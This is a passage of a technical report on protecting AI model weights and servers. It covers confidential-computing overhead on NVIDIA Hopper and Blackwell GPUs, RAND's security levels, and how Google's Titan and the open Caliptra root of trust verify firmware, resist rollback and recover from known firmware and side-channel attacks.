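### From Hopper to Blackwell, and what it costs

A large model needs several GPUs, and on Hopper they exchange data over unencrypted NVLink connections even in confidential mode. Chutes, which sells GPU computing, says a Hopper server has to assign all eight GPUs to one protected virtual machine. Host software can't reach the NVLink connections on the GPU board, so reading the traffic would take a physical tap. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Blackwell's B300 boards, a customer's virtual machine receives a partition of the network between the GPUs instead of a single device. There appear to be no independent measurements yet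 for Rubin, Blackwell's successor.

Confidential computing hardly slows computation inside the GPU. On a B300, *The Serialized Bridge* measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the GPU, because the protected link handles one transfer at a time. Hopper has the same limit, but it matters more on Blackwell.

Asad and Grunseid compared runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether protection was on.

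| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable software settings or workloads | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

One explanation for the slowdown is that each command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A simulated step of text generation needed about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the software recorded all the commands once and submitted them together, the step took only 4% longer. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. Copying data to one GPU ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte model would take about 14 seconds to load.

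The authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, though they describe their method in detail and include the bad results. They did not test whether the protection works. Slides from Nutanix put the overhead on Hopper at 0–7% for steady inference with large models but 45–70% for "load-heavy" workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. Owners should measure their own workloads before assuming an overhead of 1–3%.

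### What laboratories want and what they have deployed

The case for protecting weights this strongly owes a lot to a 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights in that report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
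- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies
- SL5: those agencies' highest-priority operations

Attested key release blocks some of these attackers' routes, such as bribing an administrator to copy host memory. It isn't enough for SL5 by itself, since a state agency could probably get physical access to a memory slot for a few minutes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out a first version of requirements for data centres at that level. Encryption also protects weights better than know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that techniques and design ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a conversation can be enough to leak some of them.

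OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for a similar design in May 2024. It proposed six measures, the first of which was trusted computing for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. GPUs would prove their identity cryptographically, and weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto those GPUs.

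A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) set out design principles and security risks for running a model this way. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, says the aim is to protect both the weights and the users' data. Both protections rely on the same attestations but involve different keys. The model's owner checks the server before releasing the weight key, and the user checks it before sending a prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open system for serving models, adopts Anthropic's design mainly to protect users.

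Public statements about deployment also mostly concern users' data. Cohere, a language model developer, offers inference in a protected virtual machine that Intel's attestation service checks. Cohere lists side channels and deep physical access among the remaining risks. Google Cloud provides software that encrypts prompts so that only an attested server can read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counted Apple, Google and Meta as running such systems by December 2025, and predicted with about 70% confidence that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch their own by mid-2027.

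Neither of those two appears to have said in 2026 that it releases its leading models' weights only to attested GPUs. OpenAI's job advert for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* mentions the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" for hardware. This shows that OpenAI is hiring for this work, but not how far the work has got. Laboratories have reasons to keep their defences private, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

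Proposals to verify how AI chips are used rely on the same attestations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, considers protected virtual machines as a way to monitor a company's or country's AI use without exposing its data. The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an output, slows inference by several orders of magnitude. But when protected virtual machines are used for monitoring, the party under inspection usually owns the servers and has a motive to forge the reports. An inspector would therefore have to rule out, among the first threats, the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

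## Roots of trust outside the controller's reach: Caliptra and Google's Titan

Confidential computing lets a model's owner ignore most of a server's firmware, but the company that runs the server has to clean the machine after an intrusion and hand it to the next customer in a known state. For that, it needs a firmware check that a compromised management controller can't overrule.

Google's Titan is a root of trust on a separate chip on the motherboard. Caliptra is an open design for a small block of circuitry that chip makers build into a processor or an accelerator. Both run their own code and store their secrets where the controller's software can't read them.

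### Protect, detect and recover

The usual yardstick for such designs is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under these guidelines, makers should protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly and securely. Engineers mostly call the document SP 800-193.

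CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification lists many of the design's requirements. One is that an update mechanism must be able to refuse an older version with a known weakness, even if that version is genuine. Another is that an attack on the active firmware must not by itself defeat the part that detects corruption. HPE's iLO 4 did not meet the second requirement when iLOBleed infected it, because the altered firmware also carried out the upgrade and reported the result.

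The guidelines cover critical data as well as code. The Secure Boot settings that NVIDIA's team changed in the host's flash would presumably count as critical data, even though no manufacturer signs them.

### How Titan checks a machine before it starts

*Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes Titan as a low-power chip that sits between the boot flash and the first component that boots from it, which may be the management controller. Google also pairs Titan with main processors and machine-learning accelerators, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips do a similar job on its boards.

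At power-on, Titan and the component go through these steps:

1. Titan holds the component in reset and runs code from its own read-only memory.
2. It tests its memory for tampering.
3. The read-only code verifies the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes the identity of that firmware into Titan's keys, and loads it.
4. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the component's boot firmware. The component can't access its flash until this succeeds.
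5. Titan releases the component from reset. The component boots, and can send Titan measurements of whatever it loads next.

Titan can read every byte of the boot firmware in step 4. On Supermicro's X13SEM-F, by contrast, the root of trust checked only the controller's bootloader, so an altered kernel still ran.

Each Titan chip also gives its machine an identity. In an unstaffed, automated room, the new chip generates a random secret, burns it into its own fuses, and derives a key pair from it. A second Titan chip on the production line signs a record of the public key without receiving the secret, and Google keeps that record in a database.

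Google's servers authenticate one another before they exchange traffic, each with its own private key and certificate. The private key is stored encrypted on disk, and Titan decrypts it only if the machine booted the versions that a policy requires (Google Cloud, 2024). A machine that booted anything else can't identify itself to the others, so it receives no jobs or user data until an automated system repairs it.

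### What happens to an altered controller image

Suppose an intruder has an administrator's login to a controller whose flash is behind a Titan chip, and wants to install altered firmware.

1. The intruder uploads the image. Titan checks its signature, which doesn't match, and the image never reaches the flash.
2. The intruder has an accomplice in the data centre, who replaces the flash chip with one that holds the altered code. Titan checks firmware at boot and during updates, so it would find this code at the next power-on.
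3. At that power-on, Titan reads the new chip and the signature check fails. The controller can't read its flash, so the altered code doesn't run.
4. Titan reports the measurement to Google's management system, which should keep the machine out of service.
5. Google restores the firmware from a genuine copy.

The last step needs dedicated hardware. On Google's custom motherboards, one root of trust holds backup firmware for the critical devices and reaches them over separate signals that work even if an attacker has disabled the ordinary network and PCIe. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) adds that the latest boards can rebuild an entire machine from one working Titan chip. The Titan chips have their own power circuits and reset lines, which makes it harder for the rest of the board to interfere with them.

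When a bare-metal server passes from one customer to the next, Google also checks these measurements across a full power cycle. A check like this would probably have caught the change that Eclypsium left on a server it rented from IBM in 2019.

This description of Titan comes entirely from Google, which uses it to help sell cloud services. The documents explain the mechanisms in enough detail to judge the design, but outsiders can't buy a server Titan chip and test it the way Binarly tested Supermicro's boards.

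### Caliptra's boot, from a fused secret to a signed report

Because Titan is a chip on the motherboard, someone with physical access to the board can insert a device on the SPI bus and feed Titan different data from what the processor receives. A compromised controller can't do this from software, but this attack is one reason to put a root of trust inside the processor or GPU package, which Google does in addition to using Titan.

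Caliptra takes up less than a square millimetre of a large chip. It has its own small processor, its own read-only code and a key store that software can't read. When the chip powers on, Caliptra starts with the DICE device secret, which is stored in the fuses in scrambled form. Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the chip's permanent identity from it and erases the unscrambled copy.

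The owner can create a second identity by burning a random value into the fuses, which Caliptra combines with the device secret. Someone who copied the device secret in the factory could impersonate the chip's permanent identity but couldn't compute the second one. The owner has to register the new identity in a trustworthy setting, because at that point only the permanent identity authenticates it. Caliptra has only two slots for these values, so second-hand buyers may find both taken.

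Caliptra then checks its own firmware, which comes in two parts. Its read-only code works through this sequence:

- It hashes the list of the maker's public keys and compares the result with the fuses, then confirms that nobody has revoked the key in use.
- It does the same for the owner's keys, if the owner has put their hash in the fuses.
- It verifies the maker's and the owner's signatures on the firmware's header, which contains a hash of the table of contents.
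- It checks the table against that hash, and each part of the firmware against the hash in the table.
- It compares the firmware's security version with the minimum in the fuses.

Both signatures therefore cover the table. In Supermicro's update check, the sender could supply a false table because the controller never compared it with the signed one.

Once the firmware passes, Caliptra derives its keys, roughly as follows:

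first CDI = HMAC(identity secret, H(first part) || security state)

second CDI = HMAC(first CDI, H(second part))

The security state includes whether the chip's debugging interface is open, so a chip in debug mode can't sign as if the interface were closed. Caliptra also wipes its secrets before it opens that interface.

Other firmware on the chip submits measurements as it loads, and Caliptra keeps them in 32 PCRs. For its own firmware, Caliptra keeps two records, one of what is running now and one of everything that has run since power-on. Data centres need the second record because they often update firmware without a restart. Suppose a chip goes from version A to B to C, and B has a serious flaw. The current record shows only C, but an intruder may have exploited the flaw while B was running. The cumulative record differs from that of a chip that went straight from A to C, and version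 B's firmware can't change it back.

To get a report, a verifier sends a nonce. It receives a log, a signature over the nonce, and a chain of certificates that leads from the running firmware to the maker. The certificates contain the measurements.

### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 add

Version 1 of Caliptra blocks only bad copies of its own firmware. It records the rest of the chip's firmware but doesn't stop that firmware from running. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a processor conference, compare it to a door that records who enters a room. Caliptra leaves NIST's requirements on updates and recovery to other parts of the server.

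Version 2.0 offers a larger subsystem that can also verify the chip's other firmware and recover it. The management controller has a part in this, because it can send the firmware to the chip at every start:

1. The controller sends Caliptra's own firmware, and Caliptra verifies it.
2. The controller sends a signed manifest with the hashes of the other firmware.
3. The controller sends firmware for a second small processor, which manages the rest of the chip's startup. Caliptra hashes it and compares it with the manifest.
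4. If they match, Caliptra sets a hardware signal that allows the second processor to start.
5. That processor fetches the remaining firmware and has Caliptra check each piece.

A compromised controller could send altered firmware, but the chip wouldn't run it. With this arrangement, recovery can be as simple as sending a good copy.

Version 2.0 also adds signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. Nobody has one yet, but keys in fuses have to last as long as the chip. Caliptra 2 requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a quantum-resistant one on its firmware, so an attacker would have to forge both. The quantum-resistant signature can use ML-DSA, a recent NIST standard, or the older hash-based method LMS.

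Caliptra 2.1, which ABI Research dates to October 2025, adds ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on a secret key, and L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. L.O.C.K. keeps a drive's unencrypted data key out of reach of Caliptra's own firmware, which would help protect model weights in storage.

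### Which chips contain it

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA govern the Caliptra project, according to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), and their engineers wrote most of the specification. It is much less clear which products contain Caliptra. Google says that it supports trust in the firmware of processors, GPUs and Google's own TPU accelerators, but names no chip model. Saarinen, a cryptographer who planned to test Caliptra's post-quantum hardware, cites an October 2024 AMD post about integrating Caliptra into AMD's product line, which shows that AMD intended to use it but not that a chip containing it is on sale.

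No maker appears to have published a list of AI accelerators or server processors that ship with Caliptra in 2026. NVIDIA has a role in the project, but its Hopper GPUs have NVIDIA's own root of trust, so that role doesn't show that its current GPUs use Caliptra. A buyer has to ask about the exact chip, its Caliptra version and whether that includes the larger subsystem. An industry summit this October is due to include a panel on combining Caliptra with OpenBMC to attest AI workloads (CHIPS Alliance, 2026), so this use still seems to be at an early stage.

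### Titan and Caliptra against the attacks

The comparison below assumes that Titan guards the flash of both the controller and the host, and that Caliptra is inside the host's processor or a GPU.

| Attack | Titan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Altered controller image | Prevents it from being installed or starting | Misses it, unless the controller's own chip contains Caliptra |
| Changed Secure Boot setting | Reveals it if the policy covers the setting or what booted as a result | Reveals it if the host's firmware measures the setting |
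| Older signed firmware | Prevents it once Google has revoked that version | Prevents it for its own firmware if the minimum is high enough |
| False version report | Reveals it to a verifier | Reveals it to a verifier, for its own chip |
| Lowered processor voltage | Misses it | Misses it |
| Takeover of a running controller | Misses it, but blocks altered firmware | Misses it |

The first row depends on where each root of trust is. Caliptra in a GPU protects that GPU but cannot read the controller's flash. The version 2 specification includes management controllers among its target chips, so a future controller could have its own Caliptra.

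Secure Boot settings are difficult for both designs because they have to change during normal use. Google states in its documents that Titan measures configuration as well as firmware, but not whether that includes these settings. An intruder would still gain little by turning Secure Boot off on a machine with Titan. If they then booted their own kernel, the measurement would no longer match the policy and the machine couldn't decrypt its credential.

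Caliptra receives most of its measurements from other firmware. The specification's threat table includes a chip that submits false measurements but gives no countermeasure. As with a TPM, the defence is that an earlier stage has already measured the code that submits the measurements.

To prevent rollback, Caliptra's fuses store a minimum firmware version that can only rise. As on NVIDIA's switch tray, a patched version doesn't keep the old one out until somebody raises the minimum. A maker can permanently turn off this protection with another fuse, for example because a separate chip on the board already handles it. Caliptra includes that fuse in its measurements, so a verifier can detect that the protection is off.

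Neither Caliptra nor Titan monitors the voltage that reaches the host. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported from a Google talk that Titan detects glitches in its own power supply, as well as laser and heat attacks, and can freeze or reset the system. These defenses protect Titan's secrets but not the host's calculations. Titan would have blocked the two versions of the PMFault attack that installed altered controller firmware, but not the one that used an ordinary IPMI command.

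The last row describes the most important limit. CVE-2024-54085 let intruders into controllers whose firmware was genuine, and Titan would have approved that firmware at every start. An intruder could still use the remote console, the power switch and whatever else the controller can reach. A restart would remove code that exists only in memory, but a file planted in the controller's stored configuration, like the one Moore planted on one product, might remain unless the root of trust or the controller's own boot code checks the configuration too.

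Google instead reduces this risk by having its controllers accept only two authenticated, encrypted protocols over the network. In servers designed by another maker, a separate processor relays management traffic, so Google doesn't rely on the maker's login code.

### Flaws in the root of trust itself

A flaw in the root of trust can undo every later check, and a flaw in its read-only code stays in every chip already made.

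Microsoft hired NCC Group to look for such flaws before Caliptra reached version 1.0. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes a review of version 0.9 in August and September of that year. The reviewers examined the read-only code and both parts of the firmware. Their aims included finding ways to bypass the firmware check and attack the derivation of DICE keys (NCC Group, 2023). The audit is useful evidence for the early design, but it predates version 2.0, which added the subsystem and much new hardware.

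Karabulut and Azarderakhsh have since broken Adams Bridge, the part of that new hardware that computes Caliptra's ML-DSA signatures, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA in Post-Quantum Root*. A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, so they recorded the circuit's power use during signature operations and compared it with the power use expected for each guess at part of the secret key. About 10,000 recordings were enough to recover the key.

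The researchers ran the circuit on a reconfigurable test chip, which gives much cleaner measurements than a large processor busy with other work. The attack requires equipment wired to the chip, so it is a concern in factories and repair shops more than with intruders on a controller. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra 2.1 includes a new Adams Bridge with countermeasures. Because the design is open, the researchers could study the circuit before it was widely deployed.

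Google also plans for recovery from flaws in Titan itself. Each version of Titan's firmware can derive keys for itself and earlier versions but not for later ones, much as with AMD's attestation keys. Suppose Google finds a serious flaw in version 6 and releases version 7. It then gives each machine a new credential that only a version 7 key can decrypt, and revokes the old one. A chip that still runs version 6, or that an intruder has rolled back to it, can't use the new credential.

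This works for flaws in Titan's firmware, but it wouldn't help if someone extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its keys, as Shen and Qin did with AMD's Milan processors.

### Whose signature counts

A root of trust that accepts only the maker's signature fails if the maker's private key is stolen, as MSI's was. Caliptra therefore requires the owner's signature as well. A thief with the maker's key could sign malicious Caliptra firmware, but a chip with the owner's key hash in its fuses would reject it. The owner also can't install firmware that the maker hasn't signed.

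If the owner hasn't programmed the fuse, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image at power-on. A thief with the maker's key could then replace the owner's key with their own, and both signatures would pass, so dual signing wouldn't prevent the attack. The chip would include the hash of the substituted key in its certificate, so a verifier who knows the right hash would detect the substitution.

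To have this control, owners must sign every release and guard their own key. If they lose the key after programming its hash, they can no longer sign updates for those chips. Version 2.1 supports transferring ownership, which matters when a company sells used servers. A small company may reasonably leave the fuse unprogrammed and check the reports instead.

Even with dual signing, the buyer has to trust the maker during manufacturing. The specification warns that someone in the factory could give several chips the same secret or keep a copy, and it leaves the process for handling secrets there to the maker. The owner's random value limits the damage from a copied secret. The published design also doesn't prove that a particular chip was built from it.

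Google has most of these roles for Titan. It designs the chip, signs its firmware and runs the database used to recognise it. It keeps the firmware signing key offline and requires several people to approve its use. This protects Google well from its suppliers and from individual employees. It gives much less protection to a customer who doesn't trust Google, because Google sets the policy for whether a machine is acceptable.

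### Machines that refuse to start

Strict checks can also take a server out of service. An intruder who damages the firmware on a thousand machines gains no control over them, but none will start until somebody restores a good copy. NIST therefore treats recovery as a separate aim. Google can restore firmware over the separate signals on its boards. On a server without those signals, staff may have to attach a programming device to each flash chip.

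In Caliptra's newer arrangement, a compromised controller can keep the processor or GPU off by not sending the firmware. It usually controls the power as well. The owner has to recover the controller before the chip can start. Recovery is easier if the controller has its own root of trust with a backup copy of the controller's firmware.

Permanent settings are also a risk. If an intruder could burn a minimum version into the fuses that was higher than any genuine release, the chip would permanently reject them all. The specification requires chip makers to control who can program fuses in the field, but doesn't prescribe how.

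### When nobody checks the reports

Many entries in the comparison are marked "reveals", which helps only if someone checks the signed evidence the chips produce. An owner of a few hundred servers may have no verifier, no current list of reference values and nobody to investigate a mismatch.

Google's sealed credentials avoid this problem because a machine with the wrong firmware can't decrypt the key it needs to join the network, so nobody has to read a report. A smaller owner can get some of the same effect by sealing a disk key to a TPM. Caliptra supports a version of this in which the TPM releases the disk key only if Caliptra lets the host sign with a particular key, which depends on the firmware that has run. The owner has to reseal the disk key before a restart that changes the record of that firmware, or the server will be unable to decrypt its data.

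Google applies the same principle to stored data. Its key service can require a correct identity and firmware measurement from Caliptra before releasing a storage key, so a server with the wrong firmware can't decrypt its drives.
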